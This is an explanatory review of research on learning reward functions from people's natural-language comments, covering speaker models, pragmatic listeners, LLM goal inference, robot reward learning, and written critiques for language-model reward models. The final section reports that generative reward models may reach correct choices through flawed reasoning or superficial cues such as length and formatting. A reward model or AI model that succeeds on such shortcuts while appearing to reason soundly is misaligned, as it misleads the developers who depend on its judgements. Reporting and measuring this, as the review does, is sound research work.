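### What the speaker model added

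After each round, the program used its estimate of the reward to pick the best flight in each of 1,000 randomly generated sets of three. Held-out accuracy is how often it picked the flight that was best under the true reward. Guessing would score about 33%, and knowing three of the eight preferences exactly would score 60.2%.

| Method | Held-out accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full speaker model | 59.1 |
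| Speaker model, reward term only | 57.8 |
| Speaker model, action term only | 52.8 |
| Direct, using the speaker model's scores | 53.6 |
| Direct, trained to predict the reward | 52.7 |

Lin and colleagues got the 53.6% by making the same switch as in the toy case. They kept the trained scores of the reward term but normalised them over rewards instead of utterances. They got the 52.7% by training the network from the start to maximise p(θ | u).

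The like-for-like comparison for these two results is with the reward-only model, as the paper's text indicates, and the gaps are 4.2 and 5.1 points. The paper prints the results beside the full model, which makes the gaps 5.5 and 6.4 points, but the full model also uses the flights on offer, which the direct alternatives do not.

The numbers in that comparison come from two tables, one for "evaluation rounds" and the other for "validation rounds". The full model scores 59.1 ± 0.96 in both, so they almost certainly cover the same rounds. Lin and colleagues report no significance test for the like-for-like gaps. Assuming the errors are independent, the gaps are about three and four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance.

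The gap may not come entirely from modelling the speaker. Lin and colleagues trained the reward term with artificial wrong answers, for example by replacing "jetblue" with "delta" in a real message. They also trained it jointly with a second model of messages that only identify a flight, so that such messages would count for less. They do not report whether the direct network had equivalent help, which might have closed some of the gap.

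The choice of test games may also have favoured the speaker model. Lin and colleagues tested on the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best. A model that assumes a cooperative speaker should do particularly well on those games.

Still, this is decent evidence that p(θ | u) is harder to learn than p(u | θ) from a couple of thousand messages. Both networks had a pretrained encoder, so limited knowledge of English can't explain the result, though it is one likely cause of the direct mapping's poor replay scores in the coloured-shapes game.

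### Near-sighted and far-sighted messages

The full model beats the reward-only model by 1.3 points, a small but statistically significant margin. The words helped most when the listener had heard only a few messages. Customers tended to mention their strongest preferences first and repeat them in later rounds, while each new choice of flight carried some information about all eight features. The action-only model therefore improved more steadily.

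The two terms also suited different messages. The reward-only model did much better on a customer who wrote "i would never fly with delta and american!" and then named two preferred airlines. The action-only model did better on "the cheaper the better".

Lin and colleagues calculated that accuracy would rise to 62.9% if the listener could always choose the better of the two models for each round. That gain over the full model is larger than the full model's gain over the reward-only one. A real listener can't make this choice perfectly, because it would need to know the true reward. It would have to judge from the message whether someone who asks for "the cheap jetblue flight" likes JetBlue in general or is only identifying a flight.

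### How far ahead is the speaker thinking?

Two papers by several of the researchers behind the coloured-shapes game treat this as something the listener can infer. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) sets out the theory and tests it in simulation. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) adds an experiment with people.

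In both papers, a guide advises a listener who is picking mushrooms. Each mushroom has a colour (green +2, red 0, blue −2) and a texture (spotted +1, solid 0, striped −1), and its value is the sum of the two. There are nine kinds of mushroom and each patch contains three different kinds, so there are 84 possible patches. The guide can see the first patch but not the later ones. The horizon, H, is the number of patches the listener will visit.

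The guide sends one message. An instruction names a mushroom to take, and a literal listener takes it if it is there and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is +2", and the listener uses it in every patch. The guide's utility for a message is

U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the reward the listener can expect in the visible patch, and U_future is that reward averaged over all patches. The guide chooses messages with probability proportional to exp(βU), so messages with higher U are more likely.

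Take a patch with a spotted red mushroom (+1), a striped red one (−1) and a spotted blue one (−1). If the listener always acts on what it has heard and otherwise picks at random, two possible messages have these average rewards per patch:

| Message | Visible patch | Average future patch | H = 1 | H = 2 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
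| "Green is +2" | −0.33 | 1.29 | −0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The instruction is better when the guide's horizon is one or two patches. When it is four patches, the guide should describe green mushrooms, even though none are in sight. In the simulations, guides with a short horizon often gave instructions, and those with a horizon longer than two patches gave only descriptions.

A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker model. If it does not know the horizon, it considers several and adds up the results:

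P(w | u, s) ∝ Σ_H P(u | w, s, H) · P(H) · P(w)

Here, s is the visible patch and w holds the feature values. An instruction makes a short horizon more likely, so the listener takes it mainly as evidence about the mushrooms in that patch. A description makes a long horizon more likely, so the listener draws broader conclusions about the features.

### The experiment with people

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people on Prolific and kept the 99 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each of them advised 28 tourists with itineraries of one, two or four patches, which gave 2,772 messages. The participants chose from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions instead of writing freely, so the listeners never had to work out what a sentence referred to.

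Most people chose instructions for tourists with a single patch and descriptions for the others, as the theory predicts. Sumers and colleagues then measured how well several listeners would score on average in a future patch after one message. A listener that knew every value would average 1.75, and one that picked at random would average 0.

They also started ordinary trial-and-error learning from what each listener had inferred. The last column gives the regret after 25 choices, which is the total reward lost compared with always making the best choice.

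| Listener | Future reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| No message | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that inferred the horizon did slightly better on future reward than the one that knew it. The experimenters had set the horizon, so this probably means that people did not always choose their messages as the theory predicts for a given itinerary. However, the listener that knew the horizon had the lowest regret.

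The pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon did better than the literal listener on average, but it gained 0.42 on the 1,203 instructions and lost 0.07 on the 1,569 descriptions. A literal listener given an instruction about one mushroom learns nothing about patches without that mushroom, while a pragmatic listener can work out which feature values would make the instruction sensible.

The loss comes from a mistake in the speaker model. A guide who cares only about the listener's reward will sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. The pragmatic listener allows for this by partly discounting descriptions, but the participants almost always chose true ones. By simple arithmetic, a listener that was pragmatic about instructions and literal about descriptions would have averaged about 0.97, more than any listener in the table.

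### When the model of the speaker is wrong

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, had already argued that it is safer to be literal. They compare two kinds of person, one who simply does the task and one who tries to teach. They also compare two kinds of robot. The literal robot assumes that the person is just doing the task, and the pedagogic robot assumes that the person is teaching. If the person and the robot share the same goal, the pairs rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties possible:

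1. teaching person, pedagogic robot
2. teaching person, literal robot
3. non-teaching person, literal robot
4. non-teaching person, pedagogic robot

The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a teaching person, so a teaching person does at least as well with it as with the literal robot. With the literal robot, a teaching person does at least as well as a non-teaching person, because the teaching person adapts to the robot. The literal robot is by definition the best partner for a non-teaching person, who therefore does no better with the pedagogic robot. It follows that a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects none.

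Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations by 60 people, who walked through a grid in which each of three tile colours could be safe or dangerous. The results supported half of the ranking, since the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't trying to teach than the literal robot did with people who were. But when people were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though not significantly so.

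The pedagogic robot did poorly with real people partly because people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the robot's accuracy fell by about ten points, which is not enough to account for its poor result with real people. A model that mixed both kinds of behaviour predicted people's actions much better but did not improve the robot's guesses about the reward.

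A better prediction of behaviour can even make the inference worse. Milli and Dragan prove this with nine observations of people who have one of two rewards. In terms of speech, people with reward 1 said "x" twice and "y" once, and people with reward 2 said "y" twice and "z" four times. Two speaker models give these probabilities:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, reward 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
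| Model 1, reward 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Model 2, reward 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Model 2, reward 2 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Model 1 makes the observed words four times as probable as model 2 does, because it is right about how often people with reward 2 say "z". But that is no help in inferring the reward, since only people with reward 2 ever say "z". The listener needs help with "y", which came from people with reward 2 in two cases out of three. Model 1 treats "y" as uninformative and model 2 gets it exactly right. The probability of inferring all nine rewards correctly is 0.125 with model 1 and 0.148 with model 2. (The published proof has an exponent of 3 where the data give 2, but the conclusion holds with the correct number.)

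One argument for direct mappings is that they train on p(θ | u), the quantity that matters for inference. Milli and Dragan note that such mappings are harder to optimise. In the flight-booking result, the network trained directly on p(θ | u) did worst, which fits that warning.

In the mushroom papers' simulations, a listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than a literal one, and inferring the horizon avoided the problem. With people, even the two listeners with a fixed horizon beat the literal listener on average. But inferring the horizon only protects against errors about the horizon. It did not correct the listener's false expectation that people exaggerate, and designers can't add a variable for a habit they haven't thought of.

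### Language models as speakers

The menus in the mushroom experiment avoided the practical problem that people can write almost anything. *QuickLAP* considers it infeasible to model how people produce free-form comments, so it uses a language model's interpretation of the comment as a stand-in for the likelihood, with a larger variance when the interpretation is uncertain.

A language model assigns a probability to any sentence. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) uses this to build a speaker model without training one. For each candidate goal, the method prompts a language model to play a person with that goal and measures how likely it would be to produce what the user said. For example, "I'd like something sweet" should be more likely from someone who wants cocoa than from someone who wants noodles. The method then applies Bayes' rule to estimate how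 probable each goal is given the user's words.

They also include a person with no specified goal. If this person explains the user's words best, none of the candidates fits well, so the system proposes new ones. This lets the listener detect when the right answer is missing from its list.

On multiple-choice questions with 20 candidate goals, the method was correct 94.4% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter language model and 88.3% with a 70-billion-parameter one. In shopping and household tasks, human raters preferred its results to those of a version that simply asked a language model for the most likely goal, but saw no significant improvement over a system that acted on the full conversation without tracking goals. A language model played the user in these tasks, so the results do not show how well the method predicts what real people say.

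*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, replaces the likelihoods with pairwise comparisons. A language model reads the dialogue and judges which of two sets of goals is more likely, and the system ranks the candidates by their wins and losses. This is closer to p(θ | u), although it still keeps an explicit list of hypotheses. Unlike the earlier method, it does not need token probabilities, so it also works with models that do not reveal them.

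On 30 questions, the pairwise method always found the correct answer when it was among the candidates, while prompts that asked for the most likely goal or for probabilities found it 56–63% of the time. When the system had to generate the candidates itself, every method scored between 27% and 37%. The choice between speaker models and direct judgements hardly matters if the candidates don't include the true goal.

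Negotiation avoids that difficulty when the possible priorities are few. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a language model scores how well the dialogue fits each of six orderings of the other side's priorities, and a separate module turns the scores into probabilities. Over 1,054 predictions, the mean Brier score was 0.085, where the score measures squared error and 0 is perfect. The developers then trained a second language model to output the probabilities directly.

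*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun et al., 2024) also uses what a person leaves unsaid as information, but without speaker probabilities. A person compares two options and describes which features mattered. For the flight-booking messages, GPT-4 extracted these features from the text. The program treats the unmentioned features as irrelevant to the choice, so it swaps their values between the two options and keeps the person's answer. With four unmentioned features, this turns one comparison into 16.

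With this assumption, the reward model needed fewer comparisons than one trained on the choices alone, both with flight descriptions and in a mushroom task with 36 people. The benefit was largest when only a few features mattered. The assumption is also more cautious than the pragmatic learner's rule, because it treats an unmentioned feature as irrelevant to one choice rather than as bad.

### Language models as listeners

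A language model might also learn to draw these inferences without a separate speaker model. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) compared language models' beliefs with the correct Bayesian answer in games such as Twenty Questions. The models' beliefs diverged substantially from the correct ones after only a few pieces of evidence when the models didn't write out their reasoning, but all of them did much better with reasoning turned on.

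Training can also help models infer preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) studied language models that recommend one of three flights in each of five rounds, then see which one the user preferred. The models have to infer the user's hidden preferences from these choices rather than from words. Before training, a model with 9 billion parameters agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as expected by chance. It agreed 69% of the time after training on the users' true choices and 84% after training on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations.

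Measuring agreement with the Bayesian assistant favours the model that trained on its answers. But that model's middle layers also represented the user's preferences more accurately, so it had learned more than which flight to name. The same approach could work for comments. A developer could use a speaker model to compute p(θ | u) for a large set of comments, then train a direct mapping on those probabilities instead of on the true rewards alone. The mapping would learn from the speaker model's inferences, so the developer wouldn't have to run the speaker model on every new comment. However, the mapping would also learn any mistakes the speaker model makes about people.

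## How do newer methods connect comments to an agent's behaviour?

Two newer designs replace the word lists and the small text encoder of 2021. In one, a large language model turns each comment into labels for particular states, and a separate reward model learns from those labels. In the other, neural networks map comments and trajectories into a shared space, where a comment such as "move slower" is a direction. Both did better than preference-based learning in small studies with people, but the first did so only when participants had instructions on how to write their comments.

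### From a comment to labelled squares

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues tested the first design on a 5-by-10 grid that represents a house. The agent takes ten steps, each up or to the right, and should follow a path that only the person can see. Pictures of furniture and household objects serve as landmarks. An object detector finds them and passes their names and positions to the language model, which was GPT-4o in the main experiments.

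The prompt has the model classify the comment before it labels anything. A judgement concerns squares the agent has just visited, while a correction may concern squares it has never entered. The prompt also contains worked examples. It names the squares as on a chessboard because older models often confused the order of ordinary coordinates.

One participant wrote that "steps 1 and 2 are correct" and went on, "Go above the clock and then through the toilet." The first part is a judgement, so the two squares from those steps get the label 1, meaning good. The second part is a correction. The model uses the clock's position to work out that the square above it is b3, so b3 and the toilet's square also get a 1.

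The reward model keeps two counts for each square, a for good labels and b for bad ones. Both start at 0.5, and each label adds 1 to one of them. The counts define a beta distribution, which describes how likely the square is to be on the path, with mean a / (a + b):

| Labels for a square | a | b | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| One good | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| One bad | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
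| One good, one bad | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| Two good | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

After this comment, the estimates for four squares rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The agent then looks for the route with the highest total. A route through those four squares and six unlabelled ones totals 4 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5 = 6, compared with 5 for a route through ten unlabelled squares.

If a comment produces no labels, the estimates do not change. This avoids a problem with the 2021 network, which treated empty messages as evidence of low value. But the reward model gives every label the same weight, even if the language model had little basis for it.

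### Four rounds of feedback

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues recruited 26 people, mostly university students, who completed 193 runs of four rounds each. In every round the agent followed its best current route, received feedback and updated its reward model. The researchers also simulated two conditions in which the agent received the true reward. A run succeeded if the final route matched the target path exactly.

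| Feedback | Source | Perfect routes |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with writing instructions | People | 25.5% |
| Text, without instructions | People | 0% |
| Choice between two routes | People | 0% |
| Sentiment of a short rating | People | 0% |
| True reward for each square visited | Simulation | 25.0% |
| True total reward for the route | Simulation | 0% |

With instructions, the number of wrong steps fell by 42% after one comment and by about two thirds after four. After the first comment, the agent did better than one that received the true reward for each square it visited. A comment can direct the agent to a new square, whereas the true rewards cover only squares it has already visited. The agent with true rewards was ahead by the fourth round, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.18).

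Without instructions, text was no better than choosing between routes (p = 0.55). The instructions recommended describing positions and asked people not to compare attempts, mention the hidden path or give directions such as "turn right". Comments averaged about 17 words with or without the instructions, so people weren't simply writing more.

The instructions had participants do part of the interpretation themselves. One of the recommended phrases, "Above the TV is good", is almost a label already. The 25.5% therefore reflects how well the system works with cooperative people who know its limits, and the result for uninstructed text is a better guide to how well it would handle ordinary remarks.

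With instructed text feedback, 70.6% of labels correctly indicated whether a square was on the target path. The figure was 63.7% for preference-based learning, which labels every square that differs between the two routes. The gap may understate the advantage of text, because instructed text was the only kind of human feedback that produced more "good" labels than "bad" ones, and "good" labels are less likely to be correct by chance. A ten-step path covers about a fifth of the grid, so "good" would be correct for about 20% of squares chosen at random and "bad" for about 80%.

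The reduction in wrong steps compared with preference-based learning was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the test treated all runs as independent even though each person contributed about seven. The evidence is therefore somewhat weaker than the p-value indicates.

### What the other methods could have achieved

The zeros in the table make the alternatives look worse than they were. Two possible moves at each of ten steps give up to 1,024 routes, but four choices, each between two routes, have only 16 possible sets of answers, so preference-based learning would have needed a lot of luck to find the exact path. The average number of wrong steps is a fairer measure, and on it preference-based learning did about as well as uninstructed text.

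A true total reward carries more information because it can take 11 values in each round. Over four rounds, this could be enough to identify most routes. But the update rule gave every square on a route the same share of the total, so the agent could not tell which squares produced the reward.

The sentiment baseline had the same weakness, and it left out the 2021 method's step of finding the features a comment is about. A full version for the grid would have needed rules to connect "above the clock" with b3 and apply the sentiment there. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues did not build one, so their study does not show whether a language model does better than full sentiment decomposition.

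### Better instructions or a better model?

Martín-Urcelay and colleagues also ran the recorded comments through other language models:

| Language model | Perfect routes, uninstructed comments | Perfect routes, instructed comments |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar-reasoning | 4.4% | 31.4% |
| o1 | 4.4% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 25.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.8% | 25.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.2% | 9.8% |

The instructions reduced errors about as much as switching from the weakest model to the strongest. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest, ended with an average of 4.7 wrong steps on instructed comments, and sonar-reasoning, the strongest, ended with 4.5 on uninstructed ones. The better models differed little. With instructions, sonar-reasoning found the exact path in 16 of 51 runs and GPT-4o in 13.

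Newer models may handle uninstructed comments much better, but they cannot recover information that is missing from the prompt. Comparing labels from several models could help identify bad ones. When five models interpreted the same comments, 84% of the labels they all produced were correct, compared with 43% of those that only one produced. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues suggest keeping only the labels that most models agree on, but they did not test whether an agent would learn faster that way.

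### A robot arm and a Rubik's cube

A table of counts works for 50 squares but not for a robot arm, whose joints can take any angle. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues replaced the table with a small neural network for a simulated two-jointed arm that has to reach a target. The evaluator watched a video with numbered frames and coloured circles, and could write "The movement from frame 4 to 8 is wrong" or "Go to the left of the blue circle." GPT-4o, which was not given the target's location, turned each comment into arm states labelled good or bad.

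A comment about a position does not specify the arm's speed, so GPT-4o sometimes returned only part of a state. The program then filled in the missing values by sampling at random from states the arm had been in. Some labels therefore included speeds that the evaluator had not mentioned, and the reward network had to learn that these were irrelevant.

Ten comments raised the arm's reward by 40%. With ten comparisons, the arm at first kept repeating a movement in which it was fully bent, and it needed many more comparisons to approach the target. Training on the true reward still gave the best result.

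In the other task, the agent had to produce an orange X on the front of a Rubik's cube. It succeeded after ten comments, while ten comparisons led to no meaningful improvement. An agent trained on the true reward got stuck with three of the five squares correct. That reward gave 2 points for each correct square, so the agent may have had to lose points before it could earn more. The evaluator could respond to what the agent was doing by describing the next useful arrangement.

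One of the researchers wrote the feedback in both experiments, and the arm results come from only three runs. All ten cube comments also state the goal, an orange X, which a person can't do by choosing between two videos. The cube result therefore partly measures how well GPT-4o can turn a stated goal into examples. Being able to state the goal is an advantage of text, but the result gives little evidence of how the method would handle vague reactions from someone who had not designed it.

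On a second cube task, the pattern of the Italian flag, five comments led to nearly twice the reward of five comparisons. The agent stopped at 6.67 out of a possible 7.88, perhaps because the evaluator was already satisfied.

### Comments as directions

Yang and colleagues use one neural network to turn a trajectory into a list of numbers, φ, and another to turn a comment into a list of the same length, ψ. They train the networks so that adding ψ for "move slower" to φ for a trajectory gives roughly φ for a slower version of that trajectory. This design does not need named landmarks or a written description of each state.

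Each training example contains two trajectories, A and B, and a sentence that describes how B differs from A. The sentence doesn't have to express anyone's preference. If B is faster, "move faster" is a correct description even for users who want the robot to slow down. The training loss is

L = −log σ(ψ · (φ_B − φ_A))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. If the comment points in the same direction as the change from A to B, the product is positive and the loss is small. A product of 2 gives a loss of 0.13, a product of 0 gives 0.69, and a product of −2 gives 2.13. A second term in the loss keeps the vectors for comments at a length of about 1 and discourages trajectory vectors from growing longer than 1. Otherwise, the networks could reduce the loss just by making the numbers larger.

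The comment encoder starts as T5, a pretrained language model. Yang and colleagues first trained only the trajectory encoder, then trained both together. In two simulated environments, the comment pointed the right way for 84.9% and 82.9% of new examples, compared with 50% for guessing. When they left T5 unchanged, the figures were 76.3% and 73.4%. T5's general knowledge of English was therefore useful, but it also had to learn how the words relate to the robot's movements.

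This training needs only descriptions of visible differences. It removes a major obstacle to direct mappings, since the 2021 network had to learn from messages paired with the true rewards the speaker had in mind. The same shared space can also work for users with opposite preferences.

The training data still relied on hand-made features. The researchers measured properties such as speed, height and distance from an object, and wrote sentences about changes in each. GPT-3.5 then rephrased these sentences into several hundred variants. The networks never received the list of features, but they had no examples of other kinds of difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the model can handle comments only about objects that appeared in its training data.

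### How a direction changes the reward

A robot could simply change its behaviour in the direction the latest comment suggests. In simulations this improved its trajectories but did not produce the best ones, because the robot ignored earlier comments and could return to trajectories it had already tried. Yang and colleagues therefore also learn a reward function from all of a person's comments.

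When the robot shows trajectory φ and the person replies with a comment whose vector is ψ, the program treats φ + ψ as an imaginary improved trajectory. It trains the reward model to score φ + ψ higher than φ, using the same Bradley-Terry formula as preference-based learning. It also samples other comments the person might have made, each with its own vector ψ′, and trains the model to score φ + ψ higher than φ + ψ′. This second comparison assumes that people mention the change that matters most to them.

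The reward model is a neural network, but a linear one shows what each comment does. If the reward is w · φ, the improved trajectory gains w · ψ over the original. One training step with a step size of 1 then changes the weights by

Δw = (1 − σ(w · ψ)) ψ + average of (1 − σ(w · (ψ − ψ′))) (ψ − ψ′)

where the average runs over the other comments.

For example, a space might have two dimensions, speed and distance from a pan. "Move slower" is (−1, 0), and the other possible comments are "move faster", "stay farther from the pan" and "move closer to the pan". If both weights start at 0, the first term lowers the speed weight by 0.5 and the second lowers it by another 0.67. The pan weight stays at 0 because the two comments about the pan cancel out. Unlike the pragmatic learner of 2021, this model doesn't assume an unmentioned feature is bad.

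Suppose the pan weight is already 2, so the model predicts that the person cares a lot about the pan. When the person comments on speed instead, the pan weight falls to about 1.75. This makes sense if the robot had just passed close to the pan. If it had kept well away, the person had no reason to mention the pan, and the weight should not have changed. A linear reward can't distinguish the two cases because φ drops out of the calculation, but a neural network can in principle, because the value it gives a change can depend on the starting trajectory. A neural network can also learn that someone likes a medium speed, which a single weight for speed can't represent.

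In simulations, the reward model trained on comments improved faster than one trained on comparisons. Using both parts of the loss worked better than using either alone.

### The kitchen study

Yang and colleagues asked ten people to teach a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person gave 20 comments and made 20 comparisons, in separate sessions. After every five comments or comparisons, they rated the trajectory that the learned reward ranked highest.

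Survey scores averaged 23.9% higher for comments than for comparisons. People also took 11.3% less time per query with comments, even though they had to type, because they watched one trajectory instead of two. Nine of the ten people found comments time-efficient, while only one found comparisons time-efficient. But six found comments convenient, compared with eight for comparisons, because comments required typing.

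Over the whole session, ratings of the robot's behaviour were also significantly higher for comments (p < 0.05). They dipped between the fifth and tenth comments, which may be noise in a group of ten.

The task was well suited to the method. The training sentences covered speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon, and the researchers told participants to aim for the spoon, avoid the pan and adjust the speed if they wanted. Their example comments included "move faster" and "avoid the pan better". The robot also chose from only 32 recorded trajectories. The results are good evidence that comments can be quicker and more useful than comparisons when the system already knows the relevant features, but the study did not test comments about features that the training sentences didn't cover.

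### Later versions of the shared space

Showing people random trajectories wastes some of their time. *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* (Hirota, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to choose which trajectory to show next. The program picks one for which the person's comment is hard to predict but the person is likely to be sure what to say, so the reply is likely to reveal something about the reward.

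Hirota and colleagues added a speaker model to predict replies. It assumes that people tend to choose comments that would move the trajectory on the screen towards their ideal one. If the robot already keeps well away from the pan, a comment about the pan is less likely, so silence about it is weaker evidence of what the person wants. The speaker model assumes a linear reward, but the program uses the model mainly to select trajectories and still trains a neural network on the replies. In simulations, using the linear reward directly gave less stable results. In a study with ten people, choosing trajectories with the speaker model raised survey scores by an average of 8.31% over random selection.

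Comments can also explain a comparison. Suppose a person always prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model trained on those choices could learn to reward the colour red, and so score a small red box above a large blue one. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds a short reason to each choice, such as "because it picks up the large box".

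Their model splits a trajectory's vector into a part that lies along the reason's vector and a part at right angles to it:

φ = φ_reason + φ_rest, where φ_reason = (φ · ψ / ψ · ψ) ψ

Training makes the first part account for the person's choice. In one version of the method, the model also learns to give both trajectories about the same reward for the second part, so colour should no longer affect the comparison if it is in that part. A less strict version allows some difference in that reward, which suits cases where the person also had other reasons for their choice.

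Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulated tasks where object colour and size were correlated during training but not afterwards. Their reward models were up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives when such correlations changed. The method leaves T5 unchanged and trains only the trajectory encoder, so it depends on T5 already giving different reasons embeddings that point in usefully different directions.

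*LaGEA* (2025) uses a shared space but no human comments. A model that processes both images and text writes the feedback, and the robot earns extra reward when its current state moves closer to that feedback in the space. This can provide a reward signal at every step, but it does not test whether the system understands people.

### What the designers still prescribe

Neither of the two main designs is a direct mapping from text to reward. In both, a pretrained model interprets the words, and a rule written by the designers turns the interpretation into evidence about the reward:

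| Step | Labelled states | Shared space |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting the words | Pretrained language model with a task-specific prompt | Pretrained encoder with further training |
| Connecting them to behaviour | The same language model, using the states and any landmarks in the prompt | Encoders trained on pairs of trajectories |
| Turning them into evidence | Prescribed: good and bad labels | Prescribed: add the comment's vector and prefer the result |
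| Estimating the reward | Learned from the labels | Learned from the resulting preferences |

The language-model design needs no training examples for the interpreter, but someone has to write a new prompt for each environment and represent its states as text. The shared space can use camera images and joint readings, but it needs trajectories with descriptions. Yang and colleagues used 321 trajectories for the kitchen task, including the test set.

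Other recent systems keep more of the structure of sentiment decomposition. In *QuickLAP*, a language model picks out the features, proposes changes to their weights and gives its confidence in each change. A fixed formula uses this confidence to balance the comment against the person's physical correction. "Stay away from cones" gets high confidence, so the comment outweighs the correction. If the person just says "Stay away!" near both a cone and a puddle, the confidence is only moderate, so the change is cautious and the correction has more influence. This addresses another fault of the 2021 learners, which treated all messages as equally precise.

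The choice of features remains a weak point. In simulations, *QuickLAP* learned about as accurately from comments alone as from comments and corrections together, because the simulated comments stated the intended change clearly. But when 15 non-experts taught a simulated car, they often said things like "move to the right lane", which did not correspond to any one feature. Here, the method had significantly lower error when it used both comments and corrections than when it used comments alone (p = 0.015). The language model did use context well, however. When one participant's "cone" appeared as "coin", the model inferred the intended word because there was a cone on the road and no coin.

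*Masked IRL* (2025) also uses a language model to mark which parts of the state are relevant, but it learns the reward from demonstrations paired with instructions. Training discourages the reward model from responding to the other parts.

### One step or several?

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* provides the most relevant test of whether prescribed steps help. After a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", the system edits the robot's list of features by adding distance from the laptop, broadening this to distance from all electronics, and removing an irrelevant feature about a bowl. It then uses demonstrations to set the features' weights.

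The researchers compared this three-step procedure with asking the same language model, GPT-4o, for the whole new list in a single request. They tested both in seven simulated navigation scenarios and scored the resulting behaviour from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best). The three-step procedure averaged 0.99, with scores from 0.91 to 1.00, while the single request averaged 0.80, with scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

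Both versions used the same model, so differences in knowledge of English can't explain the gap. The comparison is therefore cleaner than the one from 2021, and the prescribed steps clearly helped. However, the researchers designed the seven scenarios around the three kinds of edit, which favours a procedure that checks for each of them. The single request also relied on prompting alone, so the result doesn't show how a direct mapping would perform after training on examples. A newer model might also need less guidance.

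The three-step procedure also discards some of what people say. It uses comments only to decide which features matter, so "Stay *even further* away from the laptop" does not directly affect the weight on distance from the laptop. A direct mapping could learn to use "even further" if its training examples showed how much difference those words make.

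## How do written critiques train the reward models used for language models?

Developers of language models use written critiques mainly to check the reasons a reward model gives for its choices. A person compares two responses to the same prompt, picks the better one and explains the choice. During training, the reward model compares the same two responses and receives a higher reward for a correct choice if its explanation makes the same points as the person's. Once trained, it judges new responses without human critiques.

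The critiques used to train language models' reward models come from many annotators, whereas the comments in the coloured-shapes game were evidence about one teacher's preferences. These critiques teach the reward model which considerations usually matter. Their main source is the dataset *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), usually shortened to HelpSteer3, which covers general conversation, code, science and several languages. It includes people's choices and their written reasons for them.

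### Why a correct choice is weak evidence

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. A generative reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and two responses, generates a critique comparing them, and then picks the better one.

Developers usually train generative reward models by reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which is 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. The model writes several assessments of the same pair, often eight. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) then compares each assessment's reward with the group average and makes every word of the above-average assessments more likely. Training can therefore also reinforce a poor critique that happens to end in the correct choice.

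This is a minor problem in mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. With two responses, a guess is right half the time. Suppose a model finds the decisive reason for some pairs and guesses on the rest. If its overall accuracy is a, the share of its correct choices that were guesses is

(1 − a) / a

At 80% accuracy on questions with two equally likely answers, a quarter of the correct choices are lucky guesses. With 1,000 equally likely answers per question, lucky guesses would make up less than 0.1% of the correct choices.

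In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often correct choices on HelpSteer3 came with flawed critiques. They counted a critique as flawed if its main points did not sufficiently match those in the human critique. The third column below applies the guessing formula to each model's accuracy:

| Model | Correct choices | Flawed share if the rest were guesses | Measured flawed share |
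|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.1% | 21.8% | 26.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.4% | 24.3% | 33.6% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters | 65.0% | 53.9% | 44.2% |

The measured rates are about what guessing would produce, but these models probably weren't just guessing. A model can also do better than chance by relying on superficial signs of quality, such as length or formatting. And some of the "flawed" critiques may have given good reasons that the annotator didn't mention.

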